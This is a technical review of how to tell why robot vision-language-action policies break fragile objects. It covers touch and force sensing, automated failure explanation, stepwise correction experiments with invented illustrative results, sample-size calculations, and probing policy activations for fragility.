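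To decide which part the robot had grasped, they compared the gripper's position with possible grasps they had labelled as suitable or unsuitable for the task. A grasp counted as correct if at least three of the five nearest labelled grasps were suitable.

Under the strict rule, the five policies succeeded in 9.4% to 26.6% of scenes. The success rate roughly doubled when lifts by any part counted, so about half of the lifts used the wrong part. A general inability to grasp can't explain those failures, but it could explain many of the others, since even the best policy failed to lift the object in nearly half of the scenes.

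Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to faulty reasoning about which part to grasp, but their own test of the wording makes this less certain. The instruction "pick up the pan by the handle" removes the need to work out that a hot pan should be held by its handle, yet it had little effect. The policy may be ignoring that part of the instruction, which would be a semantic misunderstanding, or it may be worse at grasping handles than rims. The half that were correct may also reflect luck, because a policy that picks a part at random will sometimes pick the handle.

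Training data could again be responsible. All five policies had trained on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations whose instructions almost never specify where to grasp an object. They therefore had few examples connecting the words "by the handle" with a movement, just as a policy trained on binary gripper labels has no examples of a light grip.

The same two-part score would work for the wine glass. The experimenter would record whether the robot lifted the glass and, separately, whether it held the stem, the bowl or the rim. But this score would not measure how hard the robot squeezed. Guru and colleagues round every gripper output to open or closed before the robot acts on it, so their experiment would hide any finer control of grip that a policy had learned.

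Asking a VLM to sort the failures from images is unreliable. In a separate task, picking objects out of clutter, Guru and colleagues showed VLMs eight frames from each run and asked what had happened. Gemini 3.1 correctly labelled only 22 of 159 failed grasps of the right object and labelled 74 of them as successes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 made the opposite mistake, labelling 62 of 92 successful runs as grasping failures.

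### What touch and force sensing add

Until it breaks, a wine glass looks almost the same whether it is gripped with two newtons of force or ten. A camera may show that the glass is fragile, but it can't easily show when the grip is firm enough. A robot without touch or force readings has to choose the grip force in advance and leave a margin for error.

*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) measured how large that margin can be. Sarusi trained two policies on the same recordings of a person picking up a plastic cup in a force-sensing glove. One policy received the force readings, and the other received zeros instead. The robot had no touch sensors, so software estimated the force from the current in the hand's motors.

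Both policies held the cup in all 25 runs, so their success rates don't show the difference in grip force. The typical grip was 1.20 newtons with the force readings and 2.55 newtons without them. Both policies had the same camera images and demonstrations, but an object that broke at two newtons would usually have survived the grip of the policy with force readings and not the other.

The result comes from one cup in one position, and the estimates are better for comparing the two policies than for measuring exact forces. The result still shows that a robot may squeeze too hard because it lacks feedback, even when its training included light grips.

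Touch can also correct a reasonable first guess. In the system that Beveridge and Nayar built, vision identifies the type of object and supplies a likely range for its mass, stiffness and friction. As the gripper closes and lifts, touch sensors narrow those ranges and the controller adjusts the force. Their formula for the minimum force F adds a term to the one used by DeliGrasp:

μF + τA = mg,

where τ is the shear strength of the contact, A is the area over which the surfaces really touch, and μ, m and g stand for friction, mass and gravity as before. A soft peach flattens against the gripper, so A grows and the robot needs less force. Rigid glass flattens very little, so it gets less of this help unless the gripper's pads are soft. Beveridge and Nayar report that their method cut excess force by more than half compared with grips that didn't adapt, but they developed it for fruit and vegetables.

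Adding touch readings to a policy's other inputs may not make the best use of them. Ba, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Touch Where It Matters*, instead train a separate touch policy for the gripper. A visual policy moves the arm throughout the task. Once the gripper has closed on an object, the touch policy takes control of the jaws and updates their target position 60 times a second. Each time, it uses recent touch and force readings and the state of the arm and gripper to predict a small change in the gap between the jaws and decide whether to apply it. Because it can decide to make no change, it can learn to hold still as well as to squeeze.

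They tested three policies on a real robot in six tasks, such as opening a tube and separating stacked cups, with 25 trials per task:

| Policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Vision only | 42.7% |
| Vision with touch and force added as inputs | 57.3% |
| Vision for the arm, separate touch policy for the gripper | 82.7% |

All three policies learned from the same demonstrations, so better examples can't explain the third result. The division of labour may not fully explain it either, because the touch policy also updated the gripper twice as often as the other two.

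Some of the failures in Ba and colleagues' experiments show the effects of poor force control, although they didn't measure breakage. When the robot had to leave one cup on the table and lift the rest of the stack, too much force lifted every cup and too little left several behind. The policy that used touch succeeded in 13 of 25 trials, while the vision-only policy succeeded in none.

A policy with good contact sensing can still act at the wrong time. When Ba and colleagues removed information about the arm's position and speed from the touch policy, it often squeezed too early, for example squirting water from a soft beaker before the beaker was over its target. Restoring the information reduced failures with premature squeezing from 22 to 5 across 75 trials. Similarly, a robot could hold a wine glass with the right force but break it by letting go before the base reaches the rack.

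Some newer systems treat force as an explicit target, which makes execution failures easier to identify. In *VisForce* (2026), the researchers give the policy a desired force. For an egg, they chose a low setting that lets it slip and a high one that breaks it, varying the grip while keeping the object and task the same. In *Tacinf* (2026), the policy itself predicts the force from images, language and touch, and a controller then uses feedback to apply that force.

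With a policy of this second kind, an experimenter can compare the commanded force with the force measured at the fingertips. If the policy commands 3 newtons for a wine glass and the sensors measure 12, the execution has failed. If the policy commands 12 and the sensors measure 12, the controller has worked correctly, and the cause lies in the policy's perception, semantic understanding, safety reasoning or training labels.

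## Experiments that separate the causes

Force sensors can show that a gripper applied the 12 newtons the policy commanded, but not why the policy commanded that much force for a wine glass. Often the only other evidence is a recording of the run. Several research groups have built systems that use language models or VLMs to explain robot failures from these recordings.

### Explaining failures from recordings

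*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) converts a robot's camera images, sound and joint readings into a written summary, which GPT-4 uses to check whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If the robot missed one, GPT-4 receives the events up to that point and explains what went wrong. If the robot achieved them all but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan.

In simulation, where the simulator supplied the true objects and their states, human judges accepted 88.4% of the explanations of execution failures and 84.2% of those of planning failures. Performance fell slightly on real recordings because of perception errors. Without sound, accuracy on execution failures fell by around 20%. A crack in a wine glass may also be easier to hear than to see.

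In *AHA*, Duan, Pumacay and colleagues (2024) instead trained a VLM to explain failures directly from images. They spoiled successful simulated demonstrations in one of seven ways: the gripper doesn't close, loosens its hold, stops in the wrong place, turns to the wrong angle or doesn't turn at all, or the robot does the steps in the wrong order or goes to the wrong object. This produced about 49,000 training examples. None of the seven faults involves squeezing too hard or breaking something.

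Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, used the same approach to train a VLM that checks both a robot's plan and its execution. For execution, Guardian compares images from before and after each step. It detected 76% of failed executions and 85% of faulty plans, but the rates varied by type:

| Execution failure | Detected | Planning failure | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress | 96% | Contradictory steps | 100% |
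| Imprecise grasp or push | 89% | Wrong state or place for the object | 90% |
| Gripper does not close | 86% | Steps in the wrong order | 88% |
| Wrong object | 85% | Missing step | 86% |
| Object in the wrong final state or place | 61% | Wrong object | 63% |

The execution failures hardest to detect are those in which the robot moves the right object and finishes the step but leaves the object in the wrong state or place. A hairline crack in a wine glass standing in the rack would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

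In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on recordings of successful tasks paired with instructions for slightly different tasks, such as lifting the blue block instead of the red one. The detector was right about 90% of the time on simulated examples of this kind and 74% on real ones.

I-FailSense also detected 89% of a set of failures generated by AHA's method, although most of these were physical faults and its training data had contained none. (The set contained only failures, so a detector that always answered "failure" would have scored 100%.) Grislain and colleagues suggest that the skill transfers because physical faults, like the failures in the training data, involve a movement that doesn't match the instruction. I-FailSense can't diagnose the cause of a failure, however, since it outputs only "success" or "failure".

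*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ARMOR, a model that generates explanations of failures and revises them over several rounds. In one warehouse recording, a robot picks up a book and the cover falls off. ARMOR correctly detected a failure in every round, but its explanations first described a collision and then a delivery to the wrong place, and never mentioned the damage. Qi and colleagues propose using labels such as "damage" in training and adding force sensing.

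### Why a plausible explanation is not enough

Suppose ARMOR's explanation had been that the cover came off when the robot picked up the book. This would have matched the human annotator's explanation, but an engineer still wouldn't know what to fix, because the policy may have failed to detect that the cover was loose, or it may have detected this and lifted the book the same way anyway.

Even a perfect description of a robot's movements may not show why it broke an object. Imagine two policies that crush a wine glass with the same movements. One has mistaken the glass for plastic, while the other has recognised it but never links glass with a lighter grip. A VLM that receives only the recordings, however capable, gets the same input in both cases and has no basis for explaining them differently. If it blames vision for both breakages, it is wrong about the second.

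The benchmarks don't reveal this weakness, because in many of their recordings no policy was controlling the robot, so none could have misperceived anything. A person operated the arm remotely in REFLECT's real-world recordings, and a script controlled it in AHA's. When the script sends the gripper to the green cup instead of the red one, "wrong object" is the correct answer, but the error comes from a change the programmers made to the movement, not from confusing the two colours.

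Pacaud and colleagues separated perception errors from reasoning errors in Guardian's verdicts, not in the robot's actions. Annotators read Guardian's written reasoning for 300 samples from three datasets and found the earliest error in each wrong verdict. In 68% to 93% of the wrong verdicts, depending on the dataset, that error was an inaccurate description of the images. Pacaud and colleagues call the written reasoning faithful because its conclusion always matched the final answer, but this does not show that the reasoning produced the answer.

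*In-Context VLA* (2026) describes a policy that uses software tools to collect visual evidence before it moves, so there is more than a video to examine when it fails. The researchers sorted its failures by hand into three groups: wrong evidence, correct evidence matched to the wrong object, and imprecise movement. The recorded evidence makes this sorting more credible, but an experimenter would still have to rerun the task with the correct evidence to see whether the movement changes.

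Recordings are still useful. If a policy crushes wine glasses mainly when they stand in front of a white wall, it is reasonable to suspect a visual failure. A robot can also often recover without knowing the cause. When Pacaud and colleagues let Guardian trigger new attempts and new plans, average success on ten simulated tasks rose from 45% to 54%.

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests each proposed repair. The software adds a fault to a simulated run, computes a corrective movement and replays the run with the correction, which it keeps only if the robot now completes the task. But these faults are all errors of motion, such as wrong positions, wrong angles and stalls. For a wine glass, the equivalent repair would be to loosen the gripper just in time, which wouldn't show why the robot gripped too hard. Identifying the cause also requires testing corrections to earlier stages.

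### Correcting one stage at a time

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied oracle substitution to software that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the photograph, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a third component picks the best one. Nushi and colleagues paid online workers to correct one component's output, ran the rest of the software on the corrected output, and had workers rate the new caption.

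Correcting the third component improved the system by 27%, compared with 18% for the detector and 3% for the language model. The designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to simulated robots that follow directions through a building. It compares the robot's perception, memory, planning and choice of action with reference answers, and attributes each failure to one of the four. Substituting the reference answers fixed between 81% and 97% of the failures. SafetyALFRED's text descriptions of its kitchens were the same kind of substitution.

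For the wine glass, the experimenter could start with the instruction "put the object on the table in the rack". The instruction shouldn't mention a wine glass, because that would already supply part of the object's identity. Each new condition keeps the earlier corrections and adds one more. The results below are invented, with 100 runs per condition:

| Correction added | Runs in which the glass breaks (invented) |
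|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| "It is a wine glass made of real glass." | 70% |
| "It is fragile." | 60% |
| "Grip it lightly." | 55% |
| A limit on the gripper's force, imposed from outside the policy | 10% |

Breakage falls by 10 points when the policy receives the object's identity and material. This suggests visual misclassification, because the policy seems to handle glass correctly once the object is identified as glass. Adding that the object is fragile reduces breakage by another 10 points, which suggests a semantic misunderstanding, because the material alone was not enough. Adding an instruction to grip lightly reduces it by 5 more, which suggests a safety-reasoning failure, because the policy already had both the material and the fragility.

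The force limit produces the largest fall, 45 points. The policy had received every fact and an explicit instruction, and the glass still broke. Either the robot couldn't produce a light grip, or the policy had never learned what "lightly" means for its gripper. Comparing commanded and measured force would help tell these apart.

The glass still breaks in 10% of runs with the force limit, perhaps because the robot drops it or knocks it against the rack. The limit has to be high enough for the robot to lift the glass, which the experimenter can confirm with a scripted grasp.

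The experimenter should record how often the robot completes the task safely, as well as how often it breaks something, because a policy that freezes when given an unusually long prompt won't break anything.

### Order and joint causes

If the experimenter imposed the force limit first, breakage would probably fall from 80% to about 10%, and adding the three sentences afterwards would make little difference. The force limit would account for 70 percentage points instead of 45, and the experiment would not reveal the earlier faults. The corrections should therefore follow the order in which the policy needs the information, from the object's identity to the grip.

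Automatic labelling has a similar problem. In HumanCLAW, Siyao and colleagues assign a cause to each failed episode by checking it against a list of rules and stopping at the first match. Anyone can reproduce the labels from the logs, but an episode that fits two rules gets only the label of whichever rule comes first.

Following the right order doesn't solve everything, because two faults can each make the repair of the other look useless. Suppose a policy has mistaken the wine glass for plastic and also doesn't know that glass breaks. Telling it "this is glass" changes nothing, because it has no reason to treat glass carefully. Telling it "glass breaks easily" also changes nothing, because it takes the object to be plastic. Only the two sentences together save the glass, as in these invented results:

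| | Not told that glass breaks | Told that glass breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Not told that the object is glass** | 80% broken | 80% broken |
| **Told that the object is glass** | 80% broken | 30% broken |

An experimenter who added the sentences in order would find no effect from the object's identity and a fall of 50 points from the general fact. The problem would look purely semantic, even though the visual error was just as necessary for the breakages. Testing each correction alone and then both together reveals the joint cause, as Nushi and colleagues recommend for components that influence each other. Testing every combination of the four corrections in the main experiment would take 16 conditions, so testing only the pairs that seem likely to interact may be more practical.

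The wording also matters here. "This object is fragile" could save the glass on its own, even if the policy misidentifies the material, while "Glass is fragile" helps only if the policy identifies the object as glass.

Giving a system a correct fact can make its output worse. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting the list made the caption less accurate because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and described a person instead. A robot policy told that an object is a wine glass might likewise switch its grip from the bowl to the stem and snap it. More breakage after a correction therefore doesn't show that the policy already had the information.

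### Checking that the words work through their meaning

Any extra sentence may change how a policy moves. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found that random sentences generally altered a policy's predicted actions more than instructions naming a different object in the scene did. A change in grip after "it is fragile" is therefore weak evidence that the policy used the meaning of "fragile".

As with "gently", the experimenter could use a neutral word as a control, replacing "it is fragile" with "it is portable". If "fragile" lowers breakage from 70% to 60% and "portable" lowers it to 62%, only 2 of the 10 percentage points can reasonably be attributed to the meaning of "fragile".

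The experimenter can also call a wooden block fragile. If the word loosens the grip on the block as much as on the glass, the policy may have learned to squeeze less whenever an instruction includes "fragile", whatever the object. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person might also handle a block carefully after such a warning. But it means that the word's effect on the grip on the wine glass is weak evidence of what the policy has learned about wine glasses. If the word loosens the grip only on the glass, the policy is probably combining the word with visual information about the object.

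To test the effect of stating the material, the experimenter can use a plastic copy of the wine glass, weighted to match the original. The experimenter measures the policy's grip force on each object, first with no description and then with a true one. If the policy grips both equally hard without descriptions but grips the real glass more lightly with them, it can use information about material but did not get it from the image. If "made of plastic" loosens the grip as much as "made of real glass", the policy is reacting to the extra words or to any mention of material.

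### How many runs the experiment needs

With 100 runs per condition, chance could explain some of the differences in the invented results. Let p₁ and p₂ be the breakage rates in two conditions and n the number of runs in each. The 95% interval for the difference is approximately

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

For rates of 80% and 70%, the estimated fall is 10 ± 12 points. The data would be compatible with anything from a 22-point fall to a 2-point rise, including no effect.

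To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs per condition. Applying both formulas to the invented results gives:

| Correction added | Fall in breakage | 95% interval with 100 runs per condition | Runs per condition for 80% power |
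|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and material | 10 points | −2 to 22 | about 290 |
| "It is fragile." | 10 points | −3 to 23 | about 350 |
| "Grip it lightly." | 5 points | −9 to 19 | about 1,530 |
| Force limit | 45 points | 34 to 56 | about 15 |

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of 356 trials per policy to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. It adds that this figure doesn't account for multiple comparisons, and this experiment makes several.

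The effect of the force limit is clear. The three sentences also helped as a group, since the fall from 80% to 55% has an interval of about 12 to 38 points, but 100 runs can't show which of them helped. An experimenter could therefore conclude that missing information caused some of the breakages, but not whether it was visual, semantic or about the need for care.

Robot experiments are often smaller than this. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute runs each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots and 200 times in simulation. The interval for the difference between rates of 80% and 70% would be 10 ± 17 points with 50 runs per condition, and 10 ± 8 points with 200. The team warns of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

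The cost in glassware is considerable. At the invented rates, 290 runs in each of the five conditions would break about 800 wine glasses.

### Getting more from each run

Matched starting scenes can reduce the number of runs needed. The experimenter places the glass in a chosen position, runs the task without the added sentence, restores the same scene with an intact glass, and runs it again with the sentence. Matching keeps differences in difficulty between scenes from obscuring the effect of the sentence.

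Suppose the experimenter does this in 100 scenes. The glass breaks both times in 68 scenes and neither time in 18. In 12 scenes it breaks only without the sentence, and in 2 it breaks only with it. The breakage rates are still 80% and 70%, but now only the 14 scenes with different outcomes provide evidence about the sentence. If b and c are the numbers of scenes in which the glass breaks only without and only with the sentence, the interval is approximately

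(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which gives 10 ± 7 points. About 110 matched scenes would provide 80% power, compared with 290 runs per condition without matching.

The benefit depends on how strongly the scene affects the outcome. If the scene had no effect, about 24 glasses would break only without the sentence and 14 only with it, and the interval would again be 10 ± 12 points. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about comparing two policies and calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference.

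To match scenes on a real robot, the experimenter can overlay a saved image of the starting position on the live camera view. Alternating the conditions within a session helps worn gripper pads or changing daylight affect them equally. It also helps if the person scoring the runs doesn't know which prompt the robot received. In a policy such as π0.7, which turns random noise into movements, starting both runs from the same noise would remove another source of variation.

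Recording the largest grip force in each run gives more information than recording only whether the glass broke. If a sentence lowers the force from 14 newtons to 9, it has had an effect, even if the glass breaks at 8 newtons and so breaks either way. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that richer measures can reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies. The experimenter could use a sturdy replica for many of these runs, provided the policy responds to it as it does to real glass.

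Another way to save runs is to stop once the evidence is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary significance test and stopping at the first positive result would produce too many false positives. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a test that allows repeated checks and uses fewer runs when the difference is large. *Physical AI* reports savings of up to 32% from a test of this type.

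### What an end-to-end policy allows

Nushi and colleagues' method requires separate components whose outputs people can read and correct. A robot with a VLM planner and a separate controller partly meets that requirement, because the planner sends the controller instructions in words. An end-to-end VLA that outputs only movements doesn't, so the experimenter has fewer ways to make each correction:

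| Information to correct | VLM planner with a separate controller | VLA that writes out its reasoning | VLA that outputs only movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and material | Correct the planner's description of the scene | Correct the written reasoning | Add a sentence to the prompt, or make the glass easier to see |
| Fragility | Add it to the planner's prompt | Add it to the written reasoning | Add a sentence to the prompt |
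| Need for a light grip | Rewrite the instruction to the controller | Rewrite the conclusion of the reasoning | Add a sentence to the prompt |
| The light grip itself | Limit the force | Limit the force | Limit the force |

For a VLA that outputs only movements, all three sentences go into the same prompt. The sentence "It is a wine glass made of real glass" adds information to the policy's own visual classification but doesn't replace it. The two may conflict, and the policy may follow either one. If the sentence has no effect, the policy may still have misclassified the glass.

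Experimenters have more control when a VLA writes out its reasoning, because they can replace that text. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) did this with DeepThinkVLA, which reasons in plain text before it moves. The researchers gave the policy an instruction that named the wrong object, but replaced its reasoning with the text it had written for the correct instruction. This repaired the robot's behaviour, whereas inserting incorrect reasoning corrupted it.

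An experimenter could use the same method to change only the conclusion, from "close the gripper" to "close the gripper lightly", while keeping the instruction about the wine glass the same. But the policy might not respond to "lightly" in the same way, because the study changed which things the text named, not how firmly to hold them.

Changing the scene doesn't rely on language and works with any policy. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) disrupted tasks such as putting all the fruit in a basket, to test whether policies tracked what had happened or followed a memorised routine. Some policies froze, and others reached where there was no target.

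The experimenter could put a dark cloth behind the wine glass or tint the glass slightly. If breakage falls, poor visibility was probably part of the problem. Putting the same cloth behind a sturdy plastic cup would show whether the cloth makes the policy grip everything more lightly.

With π0.7, the experimenter could also include in the prompt a picture of a gripper holding the glass by the stem. That might correct where the robot holds the glass, but a picture can't easily specify how much force to use.

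The fixed-scene tests with changed instructions suggest that some policies may ignore all three sentences. Such policies would score 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% and 10% whichever fault they had, and so would a policy that always grips equally hard. The experimenter would then have to separate the causes using changes to the scene or the policy's internal activations instead of words.

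## Whether the policy represents fragility

Even if a policy ignores every sentence an experimenter adds, the experimenter can still examine its activations. These are the numbers each layer of its network produces as the policy processes an input, such as a picture of a wine glass and the words "pick up the wine glass". If the policy represents fragility, its activations for fragile objects should differ from those for sturdy ones in some consistent way.

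### Two ways to look for fragility

A linear probe looks for a single direction in the activations that separates fragile objects from sturdy ones. Let xᵢ be the activations for object i. To compare objects i and j, the probe calculates

h = w · (xᵢ − xⱼ) + b

and predicts that i is more fragile if h is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b, using pairs whose order the experimenter already knows. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. For a property with K separate classes, such as material, the probe calculates a score for each class and picks the highest, and guessing is right 1/K of the time.

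Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures whether objects of similar fragility have similar activations. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed it in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to connect measurements of the brain with behaviour and computational models. For each pair of objects, the experimenter calculates the distance between their activations,

Dᵢⱼ = 1 − (xᵢ · xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖),

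and the gap between their fragility scores, |sᵢ − sⱼ|. The RSA score is the rank correlation between the distances and the gaps. A score of 1 means that pairs with a larger gap in fragility always lie further apart. A score of 0 means that the two are unrelated, and a negative score means that objects of similar fragility tend to lie further apart than others.

The two methods can disagree. Imagine a policy with only three activations per object:

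| Object | Activations (invented) | Fragility score |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Steel goblet | (3, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Egg | (0, 3, 1) | 1 |
| Wooden egg | (0, 3, 0) | 0 |

A probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0 ranks every fragile object above every sturdy one. But the wine glass is only 0.05 from the steel goblet and 0.90 from the egg, and the RSA score for all six pairs is −0.22. Fragility is easy to read from these activations even though they mostly group objects by shape.

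*A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the distances as showing which distinctions a representation emphasises. A policy with a low score may therefore still represent the distinction. A later layer could give the third number a large weight and use it to set the grip.

### What a probe result establishes

A probe can score well by learning the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes that identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label in place of its part of speech, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. They define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

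A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. A probe for fragility could likewise memorise a high score for "glass" and a low one for "can". Testing it on objects absent from its training data would reveal this, because a memorised score for "glass" doesn't apply to "vase".

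Even a selective probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, describes experiments in which researchers trained language models on data where a property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Likewise, a probe might detect fragility in a robot policy trained on demonstrations that all used the same firm grip.

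A failed linear probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing. The policy may encode fragility in a way that no single direction captures, or the probe may have had too few training objects. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find which words in a sentence depend on which. A small neural network reached 92.3% accuracy and a simpler probe 89.0%, so they infer that the simpler probe missed some of the information. But the network also scored higher on the control task, so using a more powerful probe doesn't easily solve the problem.

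### Twelve properties in seven policies

Xinnuo Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, applied both methods to seven VLAs, including π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Xu took 200 objects from OXE and 88 from DROID, two collections of robot demonstrations, and labelled them for five physical properties (mass, fragility, deformability, friction and size) and seven others, such as category, material and price.

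The fragility labels came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. For every pair of objects in a collection, Xu gave it the two names and asked which object was more fragile, then asked again with the names in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry model, which estimates scores from pairwise comparisons, converted the answers into a fragility score for each object.

GPT-4.1's fragility judgements agreed with the human labels in PhysObjects about 81% of the time, while its size judgements agreed with a different human dataset 97% of the time. Xu considers the fragility figure good enough because PhysObjects itself requires only 70% agreement between annotators. There were no human labels to check the friction and price judgements against.

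Each policy then received a camera frame from 30% of the way through a demonstration and the instruction "pick up the [object]". Xu averaged the activations separately for the words naming the object, each camera's image, and the actions the policy generated. Xu reserved a fifth of the objects for testing, which gave 780 test pairs from OXE and 105 from DROID. Xu trained a separate probe for each layer and chose the best layer using only the training objects.

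On average, the probes on object words ordered 69% of the test pairs correctly by fragility, 19 percentage points above chance. Fragility ranked tenth of the twelve properties, just ahead of mass. The probes scored 41 points above chance for category, 37 for material, 31 for sound and 30 for price.

This ranking puts fragility at a slight disadvantage, because a probe that compares pairs can score at most 0.50 above chance, while one that chooses among five materials can score up to 0.80 above it. Xu also measured sound and price through pairs, so comparing fragility with them is fairer, and fragility is still clearly harder to read than either.

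The results for the four groups of activations, which Xu calls streams, were as follows:

| | Object words | Third-person camera | Wrist camera | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read fragility? | Yes, 0.19 above chance | Yes, above chance | Yes, above chance | Yes, above chance |
| RSA score for fragility | 0.21 at most | 0 or below | 0 or below | 0 or below |
| Property with the highest RSA score | Location, 0.29 | Price, 0.28 | Price, 0.31 | Price, 0.17 |

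The RSA scores come from whichever layer gave the highest value, so they are upper limits. In the camera and action streams, fragile objects were no closer to one another than to sturdy ones, much as in the invented example. In the object words, fragility may have influenced the distances somewhat, but less than location or material did.

These are averages over the policies, so one VLA might represent fragility quite well and another hardly at all.

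### What robot training does to the knowledge

The VLMs that these policies were trained from carried more information about fragility in their object words. Xu gave each base VLM the same instruction and third-person image as its VLA, and found that training on robot data had lowered the fragility score by 0.10, so the base models must have ordered about 79% of the pairs correctly. Eleven of the twelve properties became harder to read from the object words, and fragility, mass and deformability had three of the four largest drops.

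In the third-person camera stream, the fragility score rose by 0.03, which could be noise given so few test objects. By contrast, *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning on actions degrades a model's visual representations. Both findings could be right, since a representation may lose fine detail but keep enough to rank everyday objects by fragility.

Further training didn't make fragility more prominent. Xu compared five of the VLAs with versions fine-tuned on LIBERO and found that physical properties had slightly less influence on the distances between object representations after fine-tuning, in both the object words and the camera streams. This comparison had to rely on RSA because the probes were too noisy with only 13 objects.

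One likely reason the policies lost the information is that the demonstrations did little to train them to keep it. Xu suggests that demonstrations mainly record whether a task succeeds, not whether the person handled each object safely, and so may favour one way of moving for many objects.

Other kinds of knowledge seem to suffer too. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) had simulated robots answer 1,720 two-choice questions by putting a cube on one of two pictures, which requires very little motor skill. Guessing would score 50%. OpenVLA scored 89% on questions about colour, but only 49% on time and 50% on celebrities. Its base VLM scored 96% on time and 99% on celebrities.

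That comparison probably overstates the loss, because the VLM's test was different and required it to state in words whether it saw a named picture and where. For π0, there may have been no loss to measure, since its base VLM scored around 50% on every subject.

Kachaev and colleagues also trained probes to find the correct answer in the activations. In π0, the probes scored 65.0% on the best layer of the vision-language part and 55.4% on the best layer of the action expert. Much of the usable information was therefore lost before it could affect the robot's movement. In Magma, a VLA whose training mixes robot data with ordinary vision-language tasks, the figures were 75.2% and 72.6%. None of the questions was about fragility, but knowledge that wine glasses break could be lost in the same way.

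Some training methods can preserve more of what the VLM learned. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) compares text representations before and after robot training on a scale where 1 means their structure is unchanged. Standard training on demonstrations scored 0.34, and a method designed to limit changes to the representations scored 0.91. Freezing the vision-language part also preserved them, but that part then gained no information about actions.

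### Fragility or only the name

GPT-4.1 scored each object's fragility from its name alone, so a real wine glass and a plastic one would get the same score if both were called "wine glass". A probe trained on these scores learns, at best, how fragile objects with a given name usually are.

An object's name alone can carry information about its fragility. *Semantic projection* (2018) used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a program learns from text alone. It ranked animals by where their names fell along a line from the vector for "safe" to the vector for "dangerous". Rankings of this kind matched human judgements for many types of objects and properties. A probe might therefore detect fragility from the words "wine glass" even with the camera covered. Xu's probes used only the main noun of each name, which for a wine glass is "glass", also the name of the material.

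Testing on new objects doesn't fully solve this problem, because a probe may detect a broader category instead of fragility. If most of the fragile training objects are tableware and most of the sturdy ones are tools, a probe that separates tableware from tools will correctly rate a new teacup as fragile, but it will also rate a steel goblet as fragile.

Sommerauer and Fokkens (2018), in *Firearms and Tigers are Dangerous, Kitchen Knives and Zebras are Not*, address the same problem in word vectors. To test whether a classifier has learned which things have wheels, they look for similar things without wheels, starting from words such as "sledge" and "ship". They also check whether the classifier outperforms a method that relies only on overall similarity. A test set for fragility should include pairs such as a wine glass and a steel goblet, or a real egg and a wooden one.

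A probe that relies on the object's name in the instruction is a reasonable way to test whether the policy has learned that wine glasses break, because that knowledge is about wine glasses in general. It can't show whether the policy has recognised the particular object in front of the camera. To test that, an experimenter could pair the instruction "pick up the cup" with an image of a glass cup, then with an image of a matching plastic one. If the probe's fragility score changes, the information must have come from the image.

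### Heavier objects and the same lift

Xu also tested whether policies adapt their movements to an object's physical properties, but varied mass rather than fragility. Six of the policies, all except GR00T N1.7, performed 23 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 20 runs per task in each condition.

In 13 tasks with sealed containers, only the instruction could reveal the extra weight. The robot had to move "the milk", "the carton of milk", "the empty carton of milk" or "the full carton of milk". The carton weighed 31.7 grams in the first three conditions and 308.9 grams in the last. In the other 10 tasks, the instruction stayed the same, but a mug or bowl visibly contained coffee or soup and weighed more.

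People lift heavier objects more slowly, so Xu examined the ten commands from the moment the gripper closed. Let d_OX be the average difference between commands in the original and changed conditions, and d_OO and d_XX the average differences between runs within each condition. The measure is

R = d_OX / [½(d_OO + d_XX)].

A value near 1 means that the change affected the commands no more than repeating the same task did. For upward movement, the results were:

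| Policy | "Carton of milk" | "Empty carton" | "Full carton", heavier | Visible contents, heavier |
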